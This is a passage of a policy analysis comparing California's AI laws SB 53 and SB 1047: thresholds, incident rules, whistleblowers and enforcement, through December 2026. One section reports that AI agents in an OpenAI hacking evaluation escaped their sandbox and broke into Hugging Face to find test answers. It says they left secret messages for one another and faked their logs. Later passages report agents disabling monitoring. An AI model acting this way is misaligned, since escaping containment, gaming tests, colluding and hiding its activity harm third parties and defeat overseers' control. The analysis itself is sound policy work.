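Much of the group's evidence about AI's dangers came from the developers. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. The group also cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The group described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing.

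The rest of the report dealt largely with history. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while telling the public that the science was uncertain. ExxonMobil's scientists projected global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that companies often know more about a product's dangers than the public does, and that outsiders need ways to check what companies say. They added that they were not accusing AI developers of the same motives.

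These cases support disclosure when a company already has the evidence. They offer less support when nobody has it, which is often the problem with AI. A developer can publish every test it has run and still not know whether its model would misbehave in real use.

The group called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that because developers understand their models best, the state should make them publish what they know. Independent evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports would then help others check what they published. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged only 31% for openness about reducing risks.

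The group was closer to Bengio than to Lofgren on how much evidence a legislature needs. It argued that policy can rest on theory, simulation and past experience as well as observed harm, since people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. But it also gave advice that opponents of SB 1047 could welcome, telling policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older tools such as search engines.

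Bengio's work directly influenced the group. The group's summary of AI's abilities and risks builds on the International AI Safety Report, which he chaired, and quotes that report's "evidence dilemma" in full. It also cites a 2024 article he led in *Science*. He and Lawrence Lessig reviewed the draft, but that does not mean they endorsed it.

The group did not cite or name LeCun. It mentioned the sceptical view only in general terms, noting that some experts thought the less certain dangers were decades away. This doesn't show that the group considered and rejected his arguments. He had made his case mostly in talks and social media posts, while Bengio had produced a survey of the evidence for 30 countries, which was much easier to use.

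### From the report to the law

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the group had finished. The bill included protections for whistleblowers and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. SB 1047 had contained both, and neither was very controversial. The Senate passed the new bill 37–0.

In July, Senator Scott Wiener added the rules on safety plans and incidents to SB 53. His release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credited the group's recommendations and said the bill would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. Bengio had defended SB 1047 on similar grounds.

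A week later, Wiener agreed on further changes with the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Its *SB 53* (2025) sets them out. Several did not make it into the enacted law, which the final column of this table follows.

| Provision | Draft of 8 July | Committee amendments, 16 July | Enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
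| Revenue test for developers | None | Over $100 million | Over $500 million, for most duties |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | Not specified | From $10,000 for minor violations to $10 million for the worst repeated ones | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports go to | Attorney General | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

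The final version of SB 53 has no audits, although the committee had argued that the public could not expect honest self-assessment, just as a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. Bengio had made almost the same comparison in 2024. The committee delayed the audits until 2030 because commenters had said there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. Those reasons explain the delay, but not the legislature's later decision to remove the audits altogether.

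*SB 53*, a later legislative analysis, dates the Assembly's amendments to 5 September. The Senate accepted them 29–8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Wiener had complained in 2024 that Newsom's office did not engage with him, but in 2025 he thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

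### Which developers it covers

The enacted text appears in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has itself used that much computing power to train such a model, or has begun to. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue.

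The total includes later training as well as the original run. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to build a model and another 2 × 10^25 to teach it to reason, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. The computing power for running the finished model still doesn't count.

SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's $100 million threshold for training costs, so the law will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, instead of exempting them.

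Most of SB 53's demanding rules apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains a frontier model has to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to publish a safety plan. The fines also apply only to large frontier developers, so the state could not fine the start-up under the law even if it failed to report an incident.

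### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
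- evade the control of its developer or user

SB 53's numerical thresholds are clearer than SB 1047's undefined "mass casualties", but its definition leaves out some harms that SB 1047 included. If a hacker used a model's instructions to cause a $600 million blackout, SB 1047 would have covered it, but the damage is too small for SB 53. SB 53 would probably exclude a $2 billion blackout as well, because a person carried out the attack.

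The July draft included models that "assist in a cyberattack" and counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to both phrases in a letter. Neither phrase is in the final definition. The changes closely match the objections, but this doesn't prove that the letter caused them.

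SB 53's definition is a poor fit for the cheap, repeated AI-assisted attacks that British officials reported in late 2026. Each attack has to be large enough on its own to count, and an attack may fall outside the definition if a hacker supervises the tool.

SB 53 added loss of control as a danger in its own right. SB 1047 covered crimes by models acting with limited supervision, but had no separate category for a model that evades its developer's control.

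SB 53 also closes the loophole that might have let a developer cite a cheaply modified copy of its own model as a public source, because the information now has to be available from something other than a foundation model. The law excludes falls in share prices from property damage, so a $2 billion drop in a company's market value after a cyberattack would not count.

### What large developers must publish

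A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The developer must explain in it, among other things, how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

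The company chooses its own answers. Suppose one developer promises to have outside experts test every new model for biological risk, and another says it will consult experts when it thinks this useful. Both promises can comply with the law, but if each developer then releases a model without outside testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The stricter promise carries more legal risk, which gives companies some reason to word their promises cautiously.

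A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It could therefore relax a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change to the public three weeks later.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the day they make it available to others. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The July version would have required more, including the developer's reasons for releasing the model, how much access the evaluators had and what limits the company had placed on them. The expert group had recommended disclosing the evaluators' access and limits because a brief or restricted test can look like a guarantee of safety.

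The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. The July draft would have made companies publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the final law, companies send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office keeps them confidential.

Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, and each time it makes a misleading statement about risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. For the smallest company that could face a fine, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 1047's civil penalties could have been much larger, but they required a violation to have caused harm or an imminent threat, which SB 53's fines do not.

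### Incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 1047 had allowed 72 hours in every case. The public can also report incidents. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary that doesn't name companies.

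SB 53 as passed defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights is grounds for a report only if it results in death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and the July draft of SB 53 covered any unauthorised access.

Under SB 53, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to undermine its controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. This is the one kind of incident in the law that can happen before anyone is hurt.

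SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General or federal authorities. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer who works on a chatbot's interface and learns of a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

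### How the two measures compare

The table compares the enrolled text of SB 1047 with the enacted text of SB 53. The last two columns show the 2024 argument that each change most resembles and whether any document connects the change to that argument.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | 2024 argument it matches | Evidence that the argument caused it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require over $500 million in revenue | Wiener's assurance that start-ups would be exempt | Partial: the committee wanted to spare start-ups and cited Anthropic for a revenue test |
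| Harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage in some categories | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | Critics' complaint of vagueness; Bengio's concern about autonomous systems | Partial: the law cites the expert group, which drew on Bengio's work |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | None; large developers must follow their own frameworks | Meta and Ng on misuse that developers cannot prevent | None |
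| Testing | Required before release or most internal use | Large developers describe their methods and summarise results | Meta and Lofgren on the lack of agreed tests | Indirect: the expert group called the science immature but did not cite them |
| Audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | Lofgren on missing standards | Only for the abandoned plan to wait until 2030 |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | No requirement | Li and the AI Alliance on open models | Partial: the committee gave their reason for limiting a disclosure rule that it later lost |
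| Liability | Penalties tied to computing costs, damages and court orders | Fines of up to $1 million for large developers | Meta, Ng and Andreessen Horowitz | None |
| Open models | Developer must consider modified versions; heavy fine-tuners take over the duties | No special rules; a fine-tuner must use over 10^26 operations itself to be covered | LeCun and Meta | None |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | None; Lofgren had supported the broader rules | None |

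In July the committee wanted companies to disclose whether they could shut down their models. Like SB 1047's final text, the proposal accepted the AI Alliance's point about open models and covered only copies under the developer's control. The enacted law omits even this disclosure requirement.

Most of the changes favour the opponents of SB 1047, but the documents credit the expert group far more often than any opponent. The group gave a reason to choose disclosure, and Wiener may also have concluded that Newsom would veto another bill with a duty of care. Both explanations fit the record, and neither requires Newsom or Wiener to have accepted LeCun's view that the danger was remote. The law's findings state that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks.

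SB 53 also omits the legal protection that Bommasani and colleagues recommended for independent researchers who test models without a company's permission. They considered outside assessment essential, but the law only requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators. It therefore relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. In a statement with the signing announcement, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said only that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

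SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its findings, where the legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. The rest of the law does not require them to do so, although it leaves ordinary negligence law in place.

SB 53 treats open models very differently from SB 1047. It counts publishing weights as deployment, so a large developer has to publish a risk assessment with them, but it does not forbid the release, whatever the assessment finds. A start-up that spends $200,000 fine-tuning a published frontier model does not become a frontier developer. The law is less clear about whether the original developer must report an incident involving the start-up's version, an ambiguity the trade groups had complained about in July.

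### A law still based on large training runs

In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold, and the legislature knew this was a problem. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted Newsom's criticism in their July letter and pointed to DeepSeek as proof that a small developer could build a powerful model.

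His own experts had doubts about relying on training compute too. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that it "should not be used alone" and works best as an "initial filter" for models that need closer examination. Their reasons included more efficient training, reasoning models and distillation, which had also weakened the case for SB 1047's limit. They cautioned against generic measures of company size as well, because small firms can produce influential models.

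SB 53 follows the experts' advice not to use compute as the only test, but the test it adds, revenue, is of a kind they discouraged. The revenue test also means the law's main duties apply to fewer developers, whereas Newsom's complaint in 2024 was that SB 1047 covered too few. The experts did accept that a revenue limit can make sense if the aim is to protect start-ups, which was the committee's reason for adding one.

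The legislature mostly postponed dealing with the objection. It acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that this may require new legislation. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year. The final law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but omits the July draft's finding that this number captured the current frontier.

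Newsom did not explain the apparent reversal. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) calls the experts' work a "roadmap" and mentions neither the compute limit nor small models. He could reasonably have thought narrow coverage acceptable in a law that cost companies so little, but that would mean the cost of SB 1047 mattered more to him than the gap in its coverage. His warning about a false sense of security also applies to SB 53, which lets developers choose their own precautions.

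### What the two sides said in 2025

Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious support, endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, five days before the final vote. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It preferred SB 53's disclosure requirements to what it saw as the technical mandates of SB 1047, but warned that SB 53's compute threshold might miss some powerful models.

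Anthropic also had the best-documented influence on the text of any company. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that Anthropic had recently suggested a $100 million revenue threshold in its own proposal for transparency rules. The legislature later raised the figure to $500 million. SB 53 still differs considerably from the approach Anthropic proposed in 2024, which relied mainly on liability after a catastrophe.

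OpenAI neither endorsed SB 53 nor campaigned against it by name. In August it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with the federal government. The law grants a small part of this request by authorizing the Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. It allows no such substitute for the framework, and European rules don't count. After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed the provision for aligning with federal rules.

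Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. That is consistent with the company's 2024 letter, since the law does not require tests that nobody has agreed on and leaves companies free to publish their models' weights. Meta had not necessarily come to favour state regulation in general, because the month before the legislature passed SB 53, it set up a political fund to support California candidates who favoured lighter regulation of AI.

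Other parts of the industry still opposed the bill in July. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and the idea of a model evading human control "highly abstract". The legislature narrowed the definition but kept loss of control in it.

Bengio does not seem to have campaigned for SB 53 as he had for SB 1047. His influence is easier to trace in the documents, because the legislature relied on the expert group, which relied on his international report. LeCun, who was still at Meta when the bill passed, appears to have said nothing publicly about it. He may have accepted it, had other concerns, or found little to oppose in a law that did not restrict open release.

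## Whether disclosure without liability is enough

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety plan or misleading the public about risk, but it doesn't let the state sue for the damage a model causes. Whether that is enough depends on how accurate the disclosures are and whether anyone acts on them.

### The case for starting with disclosure

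The case for disclosure starts from the expert group's premise that developers understand their own models best. If developers have to publish their safety plans and test results, outsiders can see which companies are careless. If they also have to report serious incidents, officials learn how models go wrong in practice. Legislators can then aim stricter rules at problems they know exist.

The legislature included much of this reasoning in SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces. It wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient". It expected incident reports to help the government respond as dangerous abilities emerged.

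In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to carrying out the law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer. The guide presents SB 53 as a response to the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio's international report had described, since disclosure produces evidence while governments are still deciding what to do. A disclosure rule also does little harm if it turns out to be a mistake. If nobody reads a safety plan, the company has wasted some staff time, whereas a mistaken ban on a model could deprive millions of people of a useful product.

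The main objection is Bengio's from 2024, that society can't let corporations "grade their own homework". It applies more strongly to SB 53 than to SB 1047, because SB 53 doesn't require audits. Readers of a published summary learn what the company says it found, but not whether it looked in the right places.

### A dispute over OpenAI's own promise

An early test came in February 2026, when OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's safety framework. The framework called for safeguards to keep models in that category from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research and hiding their abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing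 the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

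Publication partly worked here, because an outside group compared OpenAI's promise with its conduct and the company had to defend itself in public. But OpenAI had written the promise, interpreted it and chosen the tests that decided whether it applied. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's rule that outsiders must be able to tell whether a company has kept its promises, so a vague framework can help a company in a dispute.

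The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires little more than an honest account of a safety plan that the company itself chose.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A more serious test came that summer, while OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and had put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service for fetching software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform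 where developers share models and data, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their evaluation.

According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an independent report by METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the messages, and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

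OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, but officials concluded that SB 53 had not required it to tell the state. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents soon after OpenAI did, and SB 53 had not covered those either.

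### The two definitions of an incident

The table compares the kinds of events a developer must report under SB 53 with those it would have had to report under SB 1047. It is based on AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the California Legislature's enrolled text of SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition for every incident | None; each clause has its own | The event demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm |
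| Model weights | Unauthorised access, alteration or theft that results in death or injury | Theft, malicious use, accidental release, unauthorised access or escape |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or injury | A model acts on its own in a way no user requested |
| Failed safeguards | No separate clause | A critical failure of technical or administrative controls |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No separate clause |
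| Large-scale harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm |
| Exception for tests | Only for deception, in an evaluation designed to elicit it | None |
| Deadline and recipient | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to the Attorney General |

Most of SB 53's clauses are easy to rule out because the intrusion injured nobody and no report put the damage near the law's $1 billion threshold.

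The deception clause is harder. Its exception covers evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The exception is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If the agents faked their logs to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the exception might not apply, but the state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. Snow's conclusion is defensible but not certain, and he gave it about two weeks before METR's findings came out.

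#### Whether SB 1047 would have required a report

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill had several ways of requiring a report. The bill's text mostly supports him, but OpenAI could have disagreed on three points.

For SB 1047 to apply, the models in the test would first have had to pass its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. OpenAI doesn't publish how much computing power it uses for training, so outsiders can't check whether the models passed them. At least one probably did, because the test included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

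OpenAI could also have argued that the agents were only doing what it had asked, the view LeCun took of such incidents in October. But the company had told the agents to solve a hacking test, not to attack another business, so a court might well have called the behaviour unrequested. OpenAI would have had trouble with the clause on failed safeguards either way, because the sandbox meant to keep the agents off the internet failed.

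The least certain point is whether the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the escape only revealed how dangerous the models already were. But hundreds of agents with stolen credentials were inside Hugging Face, whose files other developers download and run. An attacker with that access might be able to plant malicious code in software that thousands of businesses use, which could plausibly cause $500 million of damage. In its defense, OpenAI could have cited Hugging Face's finding that the agents had looked for test answers and had left its public models and software alone. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, but a careful lawyer could have argued against filing one.

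A report on the intrusion alone would have achieved little, because even with the 72-hour deadline, it might have reached the Attorney General at about the time OpenAI disclosed the intrusion publicly. Reports on earlier warning signs could have been much more useful. Mission Local wrote that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. If that activity involved a critical failure of controls and increased the risk enough, SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to inform the state weeks before the attack.

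SB 1047 also had a gap here, because its duty to assess a model before use did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", which is what OpenAI would have called its test. The company would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. LeCun's point that the year's escapes were preventable would not have helped OpenAI, because a plaintiff in a negligence case tries to prove that the accident was preventable.

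### Replies from Newsom and OpenAI

Wiener's view seems to have hardened over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work wasn't finished. In September he told Mission Local that the critics of SB 1047 had been wrong. He was running for Congress at the time, with hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, so he had a political interest in how the two bills compared.

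Newsom's office did not say whether the veto had been a mistake. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the question ignored SB 53, which the state had designed "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had asked Newsom to veto the bill, said they did not regret it. Khanna still preferred federal regulation. OpenAI did not respond to Mission Local's request for comment.

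However, OpenAI had already asked for a stricter law. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that the company wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and wanted developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. In a letter to Newsom a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned against burdensome state rules, asking how the Space Race would have gone if California had regulated its aerospace industry that way.

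OpenAI proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion but not a model that disabled OpenAI's internal monitoring without touching anyone else's systems, even though the second kind of incident may be the better early warning. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models getting around internal security, but a duty to protect against such incidents would not by itself require companies to report them.

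### Who can check what the companies report

Much of what outsiders know about the intrusion comes from an investigation that OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to conduct. OpenAI limited its scope. The investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two groups agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Calvin praised the report but said it left open what OpenAI knew and when. This is close to the self-assessment Bengio had warned about, although here OpenAI let outside groups do the assessment and chose which questions they would address.

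SB 1047's auditors would have seen unredacted records, but nothing in the bill guaranteed that OpenAI's first audit would have taken place before July.

In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is hard to find out because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the emergency office's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those agents were in ordinary internal use, so the exception for evaluations would not apply. The public still can't tell whether OpenAI reported this to the state or whether officials thought it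 had to.

#### The Attorney General's lawsuit

The most important enforcement action of the year relied on laws older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September and sued two OpenAI entities on 16 November. He accused them of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Neither Xinhua nor Boone reported a claim under SB 53.

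According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the intrusion.

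The figures support the idea that developers know the most about the risks, but they weaken the case for a law that depends on companies to share what they know. Bonta's office obtained the higher number through an investigation rather than a required disclosure. OpenAI may not have broken any reporting rule, because SB 53 might not have required it to report any of the 80.

The lawsuit also shows that California has legal tools besides SB 53. Bonta wants OpenAI to surrender profits, each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, and the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted every customer the company had misled. But the state has to persuade a court that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an old legal idea that judges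 have more often applied to things like pollution. Under SB 1047, it could have argued directly that the company had failed to take reasonable care.

A coalition of 15 states also demanded more information from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

#### Employees who might speak up

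A disclosure law can also draw on information from employees, who may know what a company has left out. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover staff who assess critical safety risks (CalMatters, 2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualified and weakened the safeguards.

SB 1047's wider protections could have mattered in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion. An engineer who maintained the faulty software service might have noticed the danger first, but might not have been responsible for assessing catastrophic risk. Even a safety researcher might have struggled to qualify for SB 53's protections. If the law doesn't require the company to report an escape, staying silent about it isn't a violation that an employee can expose. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident therefore weakens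 its whistleblower protections too. California's general whistleblower law still applies, but it mostly protects people who report that their employer has broken a law.

### Other states and the federal government

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, compared the three states' laws in October and found that all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Bailey called mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. His argument is strongest for safety methods, where a rule written in 2024 could have locked in a test that is now useless. It is weaker for incident reports, because a duty to tell the state when a model breaks into another company would not have gone out of date.

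New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as SB 1047 would have. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the New York law, told Mission Local that Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was a mistake because national security planners don't wait for an attack before deciding how to respond.

The Carnegie guide also calls SB 53 a "critical first step". But Ziosi and her co-authors wrote that California needs stronger outside evaluation and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The summer had exposed both weaknesses. One of the co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led the expert group whose report first set out the "trust but verify" approach. He has since joined Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates.

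The guide describes several decisions that California still has to make, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Officials could settle some of these without a new law. But they can't address incidents that fall outside the legal definition, because they receive no reports of them.

Congress could also override SB 53, because the law gives way to any valid federal rule that pre-empts it. Congress rejected one proposed ban on state AI regulation in 2025. That November, Bonta and the other members of a coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt at a ban, in an annual defence bill (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The following month, he objected to a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into overriding state AI laws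 (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

None of these efforts stopped SB 53 from taking effect. If a later effort blocks the law without imposing similar duties, companies could again choose what to disclose. That would be especially damaging to a disclosure law, because its main benefit is the evidence it builds up over several years.

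### The bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, California legislators introduced several bills to strengthen or go beyond SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1, the ASSURE Act, and the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode co-sponsored it (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). State senator Josh Becker wrote SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Bonta supports both.

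AB 1 would put outside evaluators inside the major AI companies, cover more companies and extend the rules to models in development, Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarised the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". He also noted that it lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, meaning a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed up the research further.

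SB 27 targets that process. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, companies would report every month on how they divide computing power between safety research and making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. The bill would cap the share of computing power that companies use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using a new model for such research. It could also lead to what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* called "speed limits".

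| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Bills of December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | AB 1: evaluators inside companies; SB 27: verified monthly reports |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations | AB 1: 10^25 operations |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement | AB 1 has provisions on emergency shutdown |
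| AI research done by AI | No specific rule | No specific rule | AB 1: a catastrophic risk; SB 27: limits on computing power |
| State control of deployment | Attorney General could go to court | None | SB 27: the Office of Emergency Services could limit deployment |
| Liability | Penalties and damages | Fines of up to $1 million | A separate bill on developer liability |

AB 1 revives a stronger form of the outside checks that the legislature removed from SB 53 at the last minute. An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees records the company has kept, while an evaluator who works there can watch an experiment go wrong. But evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may come to see its problems as the staff do.

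The lower threshold also partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was too small for SB 1047 to cover but exceeds the new threshold. DeepSeek's V3, the model behind the best evidence for his argument, would still fall below the threshold and outside the law.

SB 27 would let the state slow down AI research itself, whereas SB 1047 set no limit on how fast a careful company could develop its models. Some of SB 27's methods may be hard to make work. For example, if a company could use no more than a quarter of its chips for AI research, it could still double its research by doubling its chips. A researcher known as Roon, who liked AB 1, worried about using such a percentage as the limit.

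Mowshowitz endorsed both bills, though he wrote that he would not have supported anything like SB 27 a year earlier because he would have feared poor or overly aggressive enforcement. Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also welcomed the bills, including OpenAI's Jason Wolfe and DeepMind's Neel Nanda, who hoped that Google would support them. They spoke for themselves, and their employers may take a different view once lawyers have estimated what the rules would cost.

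Bengio, LeCun and Meta do not appear to have taken public positions on either bill in the first days after their introduction. The legislature will begin its main work on the bills on 4 January 2027. If they pass, Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign or veto them.
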